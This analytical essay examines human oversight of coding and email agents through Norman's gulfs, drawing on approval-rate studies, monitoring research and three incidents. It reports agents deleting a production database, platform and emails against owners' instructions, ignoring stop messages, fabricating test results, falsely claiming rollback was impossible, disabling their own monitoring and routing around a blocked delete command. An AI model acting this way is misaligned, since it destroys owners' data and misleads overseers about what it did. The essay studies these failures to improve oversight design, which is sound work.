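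Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval of each action by default. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figure when it announced that an automatic check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If only 3% of requests deserved refusal, perfectly careful users would approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Researchers need to know which commands are dangerous before they can measure whether users notice them.

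Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

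### Two readings of the same prompt

On one reading, this is strong evidence against the gulfs as an explanation. The testers could see the command and easily refuse it, but they mostly approved it. They also did worse after more requests, although the form of the request had not changed, so approval fatigue explains that decline better than the display does.

Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the approvals. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

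On the other reading, a user may see a command and still not be able to tell what it means for their goal. `git reset --hard` discards changes that a developer has not yet committed to the project's history. This can destroy a day's work, or may do no harm if there are no such changes. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private, but can be a leak if it is public. A prompt that showed only the command would fail Andre and Degani's display test, because the same command can have different effects.

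Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. The gulfs would predict this difference because plans describe the work in terms closer to the user's goal. The rival explanations would also predict it, since plans appear less often, so people tire of them less, and a bad plan can waste more work than a bad command. Many rejections may also be ordinary requests for changes. The developers Park and colleagues studied revised plans repeatedly until they were satisfied, which does not mean that every earlier version contained an error.

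To decide between the two readings, researchers could apply the strict rule for legibility by showing the testers the command again and asking whether it was dangerous. If most could tell that it was, the command was legible and their approvals would be strong evidence against Norman's account. Anthropic called the commands clearly dangerous but did not report such a test. The testers may also have cared little about the answer, because they were not risking their own work.

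At present, the decline during a session is modest evidence that the gulfs are an incomplete explanation. The low rate at the start could be due to poor legibility, old habits or low stakes.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Other users write rules that allow certain commands in advance, and these rules can permit far more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A user who writes such a rule without realising this has made an error of execution, and will no longer see the approval request that might have exposed it.

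Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

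Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. If so, they may have changed how they monitor the agent without monitoring it less. A developer who reads a summary of the changes every few minutes could catch more problems than one who approves each command by reflex.

The figures fit that interpretation but do not establish it. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they should interrupt more often once the approval requests disappear, even if they pay no more attention. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which would leave more time for an interruption in each turn. And people who reach 750 sessions may already have differed at the start from those who gave up earlier.

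A language model classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users had noticed something, but the figures do not include errors that nobody interrupted.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, and a language model judged the harm, so the difference may not be due to the type of approval.

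### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues are less optimistic about experience. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the agent takes over the work that used to keep its supervisor in practice, and the supervisor's skill and attention fade. If companies then train new agents on the supervisor's approvals, oversight could weaken further, because the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person will accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

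Some evidence suggests that skills fade when people work with AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, which reported a risk of deskilling after they had worked with AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and an AI that assists a doctor differs from an agent that works alone. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone can check an essay, let alone a program.

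Mitchell and colleagues conjecture that training an agent on careless approvals could make it harder to supervise. They call this a potential feedback loop and present no example of it. The effect is plausible because training an agent on approvals rewards whatever gets approved, but its size is unknown.

They also treat the developers' shortcuts as a sign that the ability to oversee agents is declining. Interviews from a single point in time can't show a decline, and Dhanorkar and colleagues described the same shortcuts as necessary adaptations. Samir Passi is an author of both papers and of the laboratory study, so the three are not fully independent.

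One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference shows that agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that supervising them erodes skill. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers with more experience of agents did no worse than others, but the experiment had only 36 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

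Even if skill does fade, it may fade because people stop doing the work themselves. Overseeing an agent would then be harmless to someone who kept practising. Some developers already keep practising. One on Reddit periodically rewrote a risky part of the code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice of this kind.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them. Researchers could find out whether oversight erodes skill by repeating this test with the same people over a year or more and comparing them with colleagues who still write their own code. The result would matter for the gulfs too, because a developer who can interpret a display today may not be able to later.

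### Which predictions survive at work

Developers mostly had trouble with interpreting and evaluating. They could see the code but not always understand it, or they compared their goal with a plan instead of the result. For the approval requests, nobody recorded whether testers misunderstood the command or never read it, so the failure could be in interpreting or perceiving.

This evidence does not establish the first prediction, that most missed errors arise on the evaluation side, because nobody counted the errors that went unnoticed in real work and traced where they began. The approval experiment could reveal only evaluation failures, since the testers had not asked for the dangerous command.

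The study does weaken the reasoning behind the second prediction, that people miss uncommanded changes because they have little reason to look for them. An approval request gives them a reason by stopping the work and displaying the change, yet most testers let it through. The study had no commanded changes for comparison. It also provides little evidence about delay, the subject of the third prediction, beyond showing that people can miss a great deal when there is none.

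The fifth prediction, about errors that people see but fail to correct, has some support. One developer found that new instructions did not get an agent back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Others had to review everything again after each correction because they could not tell what else the agent would change.

The idea that people rationally choose not to check explains the developers' habits better than the gulfs do. As it predicts, the developers reviewed production code closely and prototypes, where the stakes were lower, much less closely, although the tools showed them the same kind of information in both cases. It also predicts that the extra checking will catch more errors, which the interviews could not measure.

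## Deleted databases and email: three incidents

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval experiment did no harm when the testers let them through. But in three incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents deleted things their owners needed: a company's database, a teaching platform and hundreds of emails. Each owner had told the agent not to. Only one owner has published a full account. The evidence for the other two incidents is a handful of posts, screenshots and news reports, so some steps in them remain uncertain.

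### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service where people build and run applications by instructing an agent. He had spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a university blog. He had already complained of "rogue changes" and invented data, but Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day.

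Lemkin wanted the project left alone, so he told the agent to freeze the code. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) reports that he had also told it not to change any code without permission. On the ninth day, he found the data gone. Fortune (2025) reported that the database was live and held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze must have been only an instruction, which the agent did not follow, since a lock on the database would have prevented the deletion.

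It is unclear how the agent interpreted the situation. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had "panicked", which explains little. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful clue when he said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database (quoted in SFist, 2025). Production is the live system that customers use, and the agent could reach its data from the development environment, where developers try things out. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two kinds of database and improve its rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state.

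Lemkin might have used that feature at once, but the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. But according to the guide, this affected the "entire development environment", so an owner could reasonably have doubted that it would restore live data.

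### A teaching platform and a swapped file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes what went wrong on the evening of 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He was working with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists what it has created in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

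Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save five or ten dollars a month. He had also switched to a new laptop and forgotten that Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the platform and started creating everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls expecting five or six new items and seeing about a hundred. He had set the agent to run without asking for approval, so it had already created some of them by the time he stopped it.

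Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone, and show him the list first. While it worked, he copied over an archive containing the old state file from his other computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, and he did not notice.

| Moment | What the state file listed | What Grigorev thought it listed |
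|---|---|---|
| Before the agent created anything | Nothing | The course platform |
| After he stopped the agent | The new duplicates | The new duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The course platform | The new duplicates |

The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. Grigorev saw this and thought it made sense. He writes that he let the command run, while in the interview he describes agreeing to a suggestion. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers. He found out when the platform's website would not load.

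He expected to restore a backup from two o'clock that morning, but the automatic backups had disappeared with the database. The AWS console still showed that the backup had taken place, but clicking on the entry did not open it. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a copy that he could not see. They restored the database, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

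### Four messages in three minutes

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". In February 2026, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

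A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue believes her large inbox triggered compaction and that it removed her instruction. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something.

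Willison (2026), a programmer, posted Yue's screenshot on his blog and describes the exchange minute by minute. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Its commands were visible in the chat, and one, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to put almost everything older than 15 February in the trash. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes.

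The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. People can usually restore email from the trash for a while, but it is unclear whether Yue got hers back.

### A stop command that needed the exact words

OpenClaw had a stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made within days of the incident, shows that the command had previously worked only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Capitalization didn't matter, but any additional word prevented a match. If Yue's copy used the same list, "Stop don't do anything" could not have halted the agent, although "stop" alone would have.

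This is a clear example of the gulf of execution. Yue knew what she wanted, and any person would have understood her, but the system did not accept those words as a command. The chat accepted ordinary sentences for everything else, so she had little reason to expect that stopping would be an exception. OpenClaw's web interface had a Stop button, but she was writing from her phone.

OpenClaw (2026) soon released a version that recognised all three of her phrases, with "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example in the release notes. The developers had first written a test to check that "do not do that" would *not* stop the agent, then changed their minds. The current instructions, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, list about twenty phrases, including "halt" but no longer "wait". "Please stop deleting my email" is not among them, and by default a message like that only steers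 the agent the next time its software calls the model. A longer list helps, but it can't cover every way people might ask an agent to stop.

A simple formula separates the difficulty of noticing damage from the difficulty of stopping it. Suppose an agent damages $r$ items a minute, its owner notices after $t_n$ minutes, and a stop takes effect $t_s$ minutes after that. If the owner can later restore a fraction $u$ of the items, the permanent loss is

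$$L = r\,(t_n + t_s)(1 - u).$$

A better display shortens only $t_n$. Yue had noticed the problem by 6:01, but she spent at least two more minutes trying to stop the agent from her phone and then had to reach the computer. At 100 emails a minute, the agent would delete 300 emails during a three-minute delay, however clearly the screen showed each deletion.

A single command can delete an entire database before anyone has time to react, so the owner can only block the command beforehand or undo it afterwards. Lemkin and Grigorev both had a way to recover their data, but an agent or a console indicated that they did not. The gulf of execution remains in such cases because people can't use a control they don't know about.

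Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, stored backups outside Terraform's control, and set up a nightly test that a backup can be restored. His agent no longer runs Terraform commands. He considers it safer to deny an agent access to production than to block particular commands, and mentions a post about an agent that could not use a deletion command and wrote a Python program to do the deletion instead. That story is second-hand, but approval rules that allow any Python program would permit the same workaround.

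### When the agent has the wrong idea

Grigorev's state file worked like a mode, because it determined what `terraform destroy` would delete. He expected the command to remove the duplicates, but with the state file then in place it would remove the platform. His mistake was the same kind as a pilot's mode confusion. The agent seems to have made it too, since it proposed the command to finish the cleanup even though the agent itself had replaced the state file. According to Fortune (2026), the setup confused the automation about what was "real" and what was safe to delete.

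An autopilot in heading mode holds a heading but does not assess whether the aircraft should be in that mode, so only the pilots can be wrong about it. An agent chooses its actions using a description of the situation, assembled from instructions, files and the results of earlier commands, and that description can be false. Calling this a "belief" is convenient, but nobody has examined what the model represented at the time, and it may just have followed a common routine for cleaning up.

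This makes it harder to apply Andre and Degani's comparison of the user's model with the machine. Grigorev and his agent agreed that they were deleting duplicates, and both were wrong. A display that showed only the agent's understanding would have reassured him. An analyst would have to compare what the user thinks, what the agent is acting on, and what the command will really do.

Terraform normally lists everything that `destroy` will delete and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. The list would have come from the state file rather than the agent's account, and it would have named the production database, though Grigorev might still have approved the deletion without reading the list.

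Yue's agent made a different mistake by acting as though it had permission to delete emails. As far as anyone knows, it did not confuse her real inbox with the toy one. Querying the mail service for the inbox's contents would not have corrected the mistake. Her instruction needed to be stored where compaction could not remove it, or the software had to block deletions until she approved them.

### Reports written by the agent itself

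In Norman's account, a designer creates the system image. The misleading plate on Norman's refrigerator was the same for every owner, so someone could find the mistake and correct it. But an agent writes part of its own system image as it works, and it may describe one action correctly and the next one wrongly in the same confident style. The Magentic-UI log, for example, listed an item that was not in the pizza order.

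Lemkin needed to know whether he could recover the data, and Replit's agent gave him a false report. The agent had reportedly also fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI has described an agent that falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring.

An agent's confession is no more reliable than its other reports. After the deletions, Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction not to act. Landymore quotes the reply in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent could have written this whether or not the instruction was available while it was deleting, because Yue's question had just brought the instruction up again. So although the reply seems to conflict with her explanation that compaction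 had removed the instruction, it doesn't disprove it. The figure of "hundreds" of emails comes from the same reply.

OpenClaw also promised that it would not happen again and saved a rule to show the plan and get approval before acting. The rule is in a memory file whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This addresses one possible cause, the loss of an instruction during compaction, but the agent could still disobey the rule. Replit's agent had disregarded a very similar directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

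Agents' reports can also be accurate and useful. Claude Code correctly explained why Terraform was creating so many items, and it told Grigorev plainly that his database was gone. But he could not tell from the wording which of its reports to trust. He learned of the damage from the website and confirmed it in the AWS console. Lemkin tried rollback and found that it worked. Designers of recovery tools could make such checks easier by showing the available backups on a page that the agent does not write.

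### Seeing the error and failing to correct it

Grigorev failed first at perceiving, when he missed the replacement of the state file, and then at evaluating the proposed command. Yue failed at specifying the action that would stop the agent. Lemkin's case is harder to place, because he gave a clear instruction and was apparently away when the agent broke it. Grigorev's failure to notice the replacement fits the second prediction, that people overlook changes they did not command. But he quickly noticed the unrequested items that Terraform was creating, and Yue quickly noticed the unrequested deletions, so the visibility of a change seems to matter at least as much as whether the person commanded it.

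Complacency explains part of what happened better than the gulfs do. Yue said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the toy inbox, and Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent. Grigorev also believes he would never have unpacked the production file and then run `destroy` if he had been working by hand. This supports the out-of-the-loop explanation, though he is judging in hindsight. Neither complacency nor being out of the loop explains why "STOP OPENCLAW" failed, because Yue was paying full attention when she sent it.

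Yue's case gives the strongest support to the fifth prediction, about errors that people see but fail to correct because they cannot foresee or undo the effect of a correction. But it also suggests that the prediction is too narrow. Yue failed because the control did not respond to her repeated attempts to stop the agent, not because she was hesitating over the consequences. Lemkin nearly gave up a correction that would have worked. In Grigorev's case, the deletion was itself part of a correction, and the duplicates he wanted to remove were a minor nuisance compared with the loss of the platform. A better prediction would be that people fail to correct errors, or make them worse, when they lack a control that works in time and whose effect they can foresee.

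Three selected incidents can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well. They also became known for reasons that have little to do with frequency. Yue's job made her mistake news, and her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Even so, the AI Incident Database did not create its entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), until 18 June. Cases that fit the fifth prediction are also more likely to be publicised, since Yue would have had much less to post about if she had typed only "stop" and the agent had halted after ten emails.

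## A spreadsheet agent designed around the gulfs

Yue could not stop her agent, and Grigorev could not foresee what his correction would delete. PISTA, an experimental agent for Microsoft Excel, is designed to prevent both problems by pausing as it works and keeping the old version whenever the user changes something. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) sorted users' difficulties by gulf and designed features to address each one, so their work tests Norman's account as a guide to design.

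Norman used the spreadsheet as an example of an easily understood tool, but accountants who ask an agent to build one don't write its formulas themselves. They receive a grid of numbers with the formulas hidden behind them. The agent's decisions also go straight into a document that the user is responsible for.

### Five difficulties with a warehouse order

Sabouri and colleagues first asked eight people, six of whom used spreadsheets daily, to calculate the cost of restocking a food warehouse. An early version of the agent carried out its plan one step at a time, highlighted the cells it had changed, and let users correct a single step. The participants liked working in steps but still had five difficulties.

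| Gulf | Difficulty | People | What PISTA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Could not ask why the agent had made a choice | 3 | Reasons for each step and a box for questions |
| Evaluation | Could see new values but not the formulas behind them | 4 | The formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills |
| Execution | Feared edits whose effects they could not foresee or reverse | 5 | Branches that preserve the earlier version |
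| Envisioning | Could not state all their requirements at the start | 3 | An editable list of requirements |
| Envisioning | Did not know what to question or what else to try | 8 | Suggested questions and edits |

The researchers used the gulfs to organise difficulties that users had already described, not to predict them. The last difficulty could also be classed under the gulf of evaluation. Many of the programmers who missed silent defects had the same difficulty.

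### Is envisioning a third gulf?

The term "gulf of envisioning" comes from *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023). In one example, a person asks a language model to "Write a toast for Taylor". The request doesn't mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf, or that the toast should be funny and last about five minutes. To include these details, the person has to imagine the toast before seeing one.

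They divide the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to define a task so that the model can do it, for example what a one-page summary of a two-page text should keep. The instruction gap is not knowing which words will get the result you want, since small changes in wording can produce very different output. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the result. Someone who never planned the toast has little to compare the draft with, so they may accept it.

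Subramonyam and colleagues argue that designers had mostly taken intentions for granted. A person who clicks "Bold" presumably wants bold text, and nobody needs to ask how they came to want it. Language models do most of the specifying and executing, so forming the intention becomes the user's main work. Subramonyam and colleagues also distinguish the intentionality gap from the gulf of evaluation. Clearer feedback can narrow the gulf of evaluation, but it can't replace an intention the user never formed.

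Norman's chapter already covers most of this. He lists forming an intention as the first of four segments that bridge the gulf of execution, and his letter writer began with only a vague wish for a better-looking letter. In his terms, the capability and instruction gaps are difficulties in forming an intention and specifying an action. The intentionality gap also starts during execution, but it causes trouble during evaluation, which Norman describes as comparing the result with the person's goals and intentions.

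Envisioning is better understood as a group of difficulties in forming goals and intentions than as a third gulf. A better argument for a separate gulf is that Norman's two lie between a person and a machine, while deciding what to say about Taylor would be just as hard with pen and paper. Subramonyam and colleagues describe this kind of planning as independent of the technology. But that makes it part of setting the goal, which comes before either gulf. The name is still useful because it draws attention to stages that designers had neglected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), which treats envisioning as a new gulf, recommends both interfaces that help people express what they want and models that interpret it better.

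### One correction to a tax return

PISTA runs in a panel beside the spreadsheet. Before it starts, it lists its planned actions and the requirements it has inferred, such as how to treat missing values. The user can change the requirements. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations because participants found very short steps tedious.

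Sabouri and colleagues illustrate the system with a tax return. Suppose a photographer has earned \$50,000 and listed \$12,000 of expenses, including \$1,200 of phone bills, and that half the calls were private. If $Y$ is income, $E$ is deductible expenses and $t$ is a flat tax rate of 20%, the tax is

$$T = t(Y - E).$$

An agent that deducts every expense calculates a tax bill of \$7,600, which looks plausible. PISTA would pause after adding up the expenses and show a formula that sums the whole column. The photographer sees the formula, remembers the private calls, clicks "Edit" and types "count only half of the phone bills". Deductible expenses fall to \$11,400.

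The later steps depend on that figure, so PISTA recalculates them in a new branch, giving a tax of \$7,720. The original branch remains, and the photographer can switch between the two to see that the correction adds \$120. The photographer doesn't have to predict the effect of the edit, because they can see it and go back.

The photographer still has to know that private calls don't count, which the formula doesn't show. Branching also works only inside the spreadsheet, so the photographer can't use it to withdraw a tax return they have already filed.

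### Sixteen people and two agents

To test PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to do one financial task with it and another with an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent was PISTA without its special features; it changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarized what it had done. Each task had five requirements, and a financial analyst had confirmed that people could finish it in 15 minutes.

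| Average per session | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in success rates amounts to about two more requirements met out of 80. The number of problems found was 34 with PISTA and 28 without it, but the researchers report no significance test for this difference, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. With only 16 people and widely varying results, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it gives little reason to think the finished work was better.

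Participants explained the agent's work significantly better after using PISTA, as measured by how often they mentioned steps, mechanisms, formulas, particular cells and errors. After using the ordinary agent, they talked mainly about its errors. However, people who had just read PISTA's explanations had more details to repeat, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that they could judge the work better.

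Twelve of the 16 said PISTA gave them a stronger sense of ownership, and participants also felt more in control. These feelings may matter to someone who has to defend a spreadsheet to a manager, but they could also make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

People wrote shorter prompts with PISTA because they could refer to the current step without restating the whole task. They also sent fewer prompts, though the paper gives the average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, compared with 4.00 for the ordinary agent. The paper reports no completion times, so how much time the pauses added is unknown.

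An earlier study of stepwise data analysis also found that people felt more in control but weren't clearly better at checking the work. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people a conversational tool and two tools that divided the work into editable parts. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when errors remained. This happened 13 times with the conversational tool and 8 times with the tool that worked one step at a time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average completion times were similar.

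### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment can't establish this because PISTA differed from the ordinary agent in its explanations, visible formulas, suggestions and branches, as well as in when people saw the work. Isolating the effect of timing would require a second group that received the same explanations and controls after the agent had finished. The claim that people caught errors they would have missed in a later review rests on what participants said they would have missed.

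Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *From Review to Reuse* that better review after a run can help. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that all contained an error. They judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference.

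The diagram helped most when the error affected the structure of the work. In one task, the user wanted relevant news articles posted to Slack (a workplace chat service) and the rest saved in a spreadsheet, but the prompt swapped the two groups. One person in six noticed this without the diagram, and five in six did with it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. The diagram could show that the agent had checked the location but not that the place didn't exist, and the share who noticed rose only from two in six to three in six. The flowchart in the Magentic-UI studies had the same weakness.

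People were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they compared different kinds of evidence, such as the prompt and the output, but in only 1 of the 10 where they looked at the output alone. More careful people may have chosen to compare, so comparing may explain only part of the difference. And because every run was faulty, someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. Wu and colleagues' result is still enough to show that review after a run can be improved, but not every new display helps. The redesigned Magentic-UI trace did not raise the number of errors caught.

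Taking part in planning and execution doesn't reliably help either. When He and colleagues let people approve or correct each action, the success rate on a travel task rose from about 5% to about 23%, because participants could see and replace a wrong itinerary. Across all six tasks, however, the success rate was 54% for people who took no part in planning or execution and 56% for those who took part in both. The second group also reported a heavier mental load.

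The clearest evidence on timing comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which kept the interface the same and varied only when people checked. Its 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Checking at chosen points during the task took 229 seconds on average, including repairs, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. Checking during the task saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. Four out of five participants preferred checking during the task. The experiment measured how quickly people finished, not how many errors they missed, so it is better evidence that participation avoids wasted work than that it helps people catch errors.

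### Hundreds of steps and several agents

Zhou and colleagues' tasks had only 8 to 16 steps. A simplified version of their model suggests what happens in longer ones. Suppose a check takes $c$ seconds, redoing a step takes $r$ seconds, and each step has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong. Checking every $k$ steps costs $c/k$ seconds per step. An error spoils about half the steps since the last check, which adds an average of $\varepsilon r k/2$ seconds per step. The total is lowest when

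$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\varepsilon r}}.$$

With $c = 10$ and $r = 20$, an agent that makes one error in 50 steps needs a check about every 7 steps, or 43 checks in a task of 300 steps. An agent that makes one error in 5,000 steps needs a check about every 71 steps, or four in the same task. Stepwise review can therefore remain practical in long tasks if the number of checks falls as agents improve. PISTA instead pauses for certain kinds of change, however reliable the agent is. A workbook with hundreds of new formulas could require hundreds of pauses, which risks approval fatigue. One person in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

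The formula counts only time and assumes that people notice every error when they check. It would allow an agent to delete a database between two checks if deletions were rare enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

The time a person has for reviews also limits how many agents they can supervise at once. If each agent works for a minute between pauses and each review takes 30 seconds, three agents take up all of a person's time. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers about running coding agents in parallel, and 8 of them usually ran three. In a separate test with 16 developers, the researchers added a planning tool and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. Developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate but did not feel significantly more in control or more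 successful at redirecting the agents.

A second AI system could also choose what the person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as monitors that look for consequential decisions, such as a change in how software calculates a score, and collect the evidence for them. Organizing the evidence by what the agent had done improved the monitors' results in most tests, but all eight still missed many of these decisions. Such a monitor could make long runs manageable, but a user who sees only its selection is unlikely to notice what it left out.

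### Delay, display and correction

The third prediction, that people miss more errors when there is a longer delay between instruction and inspection, remains untested. PISTA shortened the delay but also changed much else. Zhou and colleagues varied when people checked, but a check at the end also covered more steps, so their results can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of having more work to inspect.

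The fourth prediction was that showing the state in terms of the user's goal helps, while showing more of the process does not. Several participants said PISTA's list of requirements had exposed discrepancies they would have missed, which gives the first half some support. Wu and colleagues' diagram contradicts the second half, since it shows the process and more than doubled the number of correct judgements. Process information seems to help when it shows where the error is and people compare it with what they asked for.

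The fifth prediction concerned people who see an error but don't correct it because they can't foresee or undo the effect of the correction. It has the best support of the three. Five of the eight people in the first PISTA study hesitated to edit for this reason, and 15 of 16 used branches once PISTA offered them. Users in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study also avoided changing early steps because the tool would discard their later edits. But nobody counted the errors that people saw and left alone, and making correction easier did not clearly produce better spreadsheets. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people still have difficulty putting the correction into words, which is a problem at the stages of forming the intention and specifying the action.

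The out-of-the-loop explanation gets little support, because PISTA's users understood more of the agent's work but did not produce clearly better results. A rational refusal to spend effort on checking explains the preference for short, local checks at least as well as the gulfs do, because such checks take less effort. Complacency may explain the participant who checked less thoroughly with PISTA. One of Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants likewise felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step.
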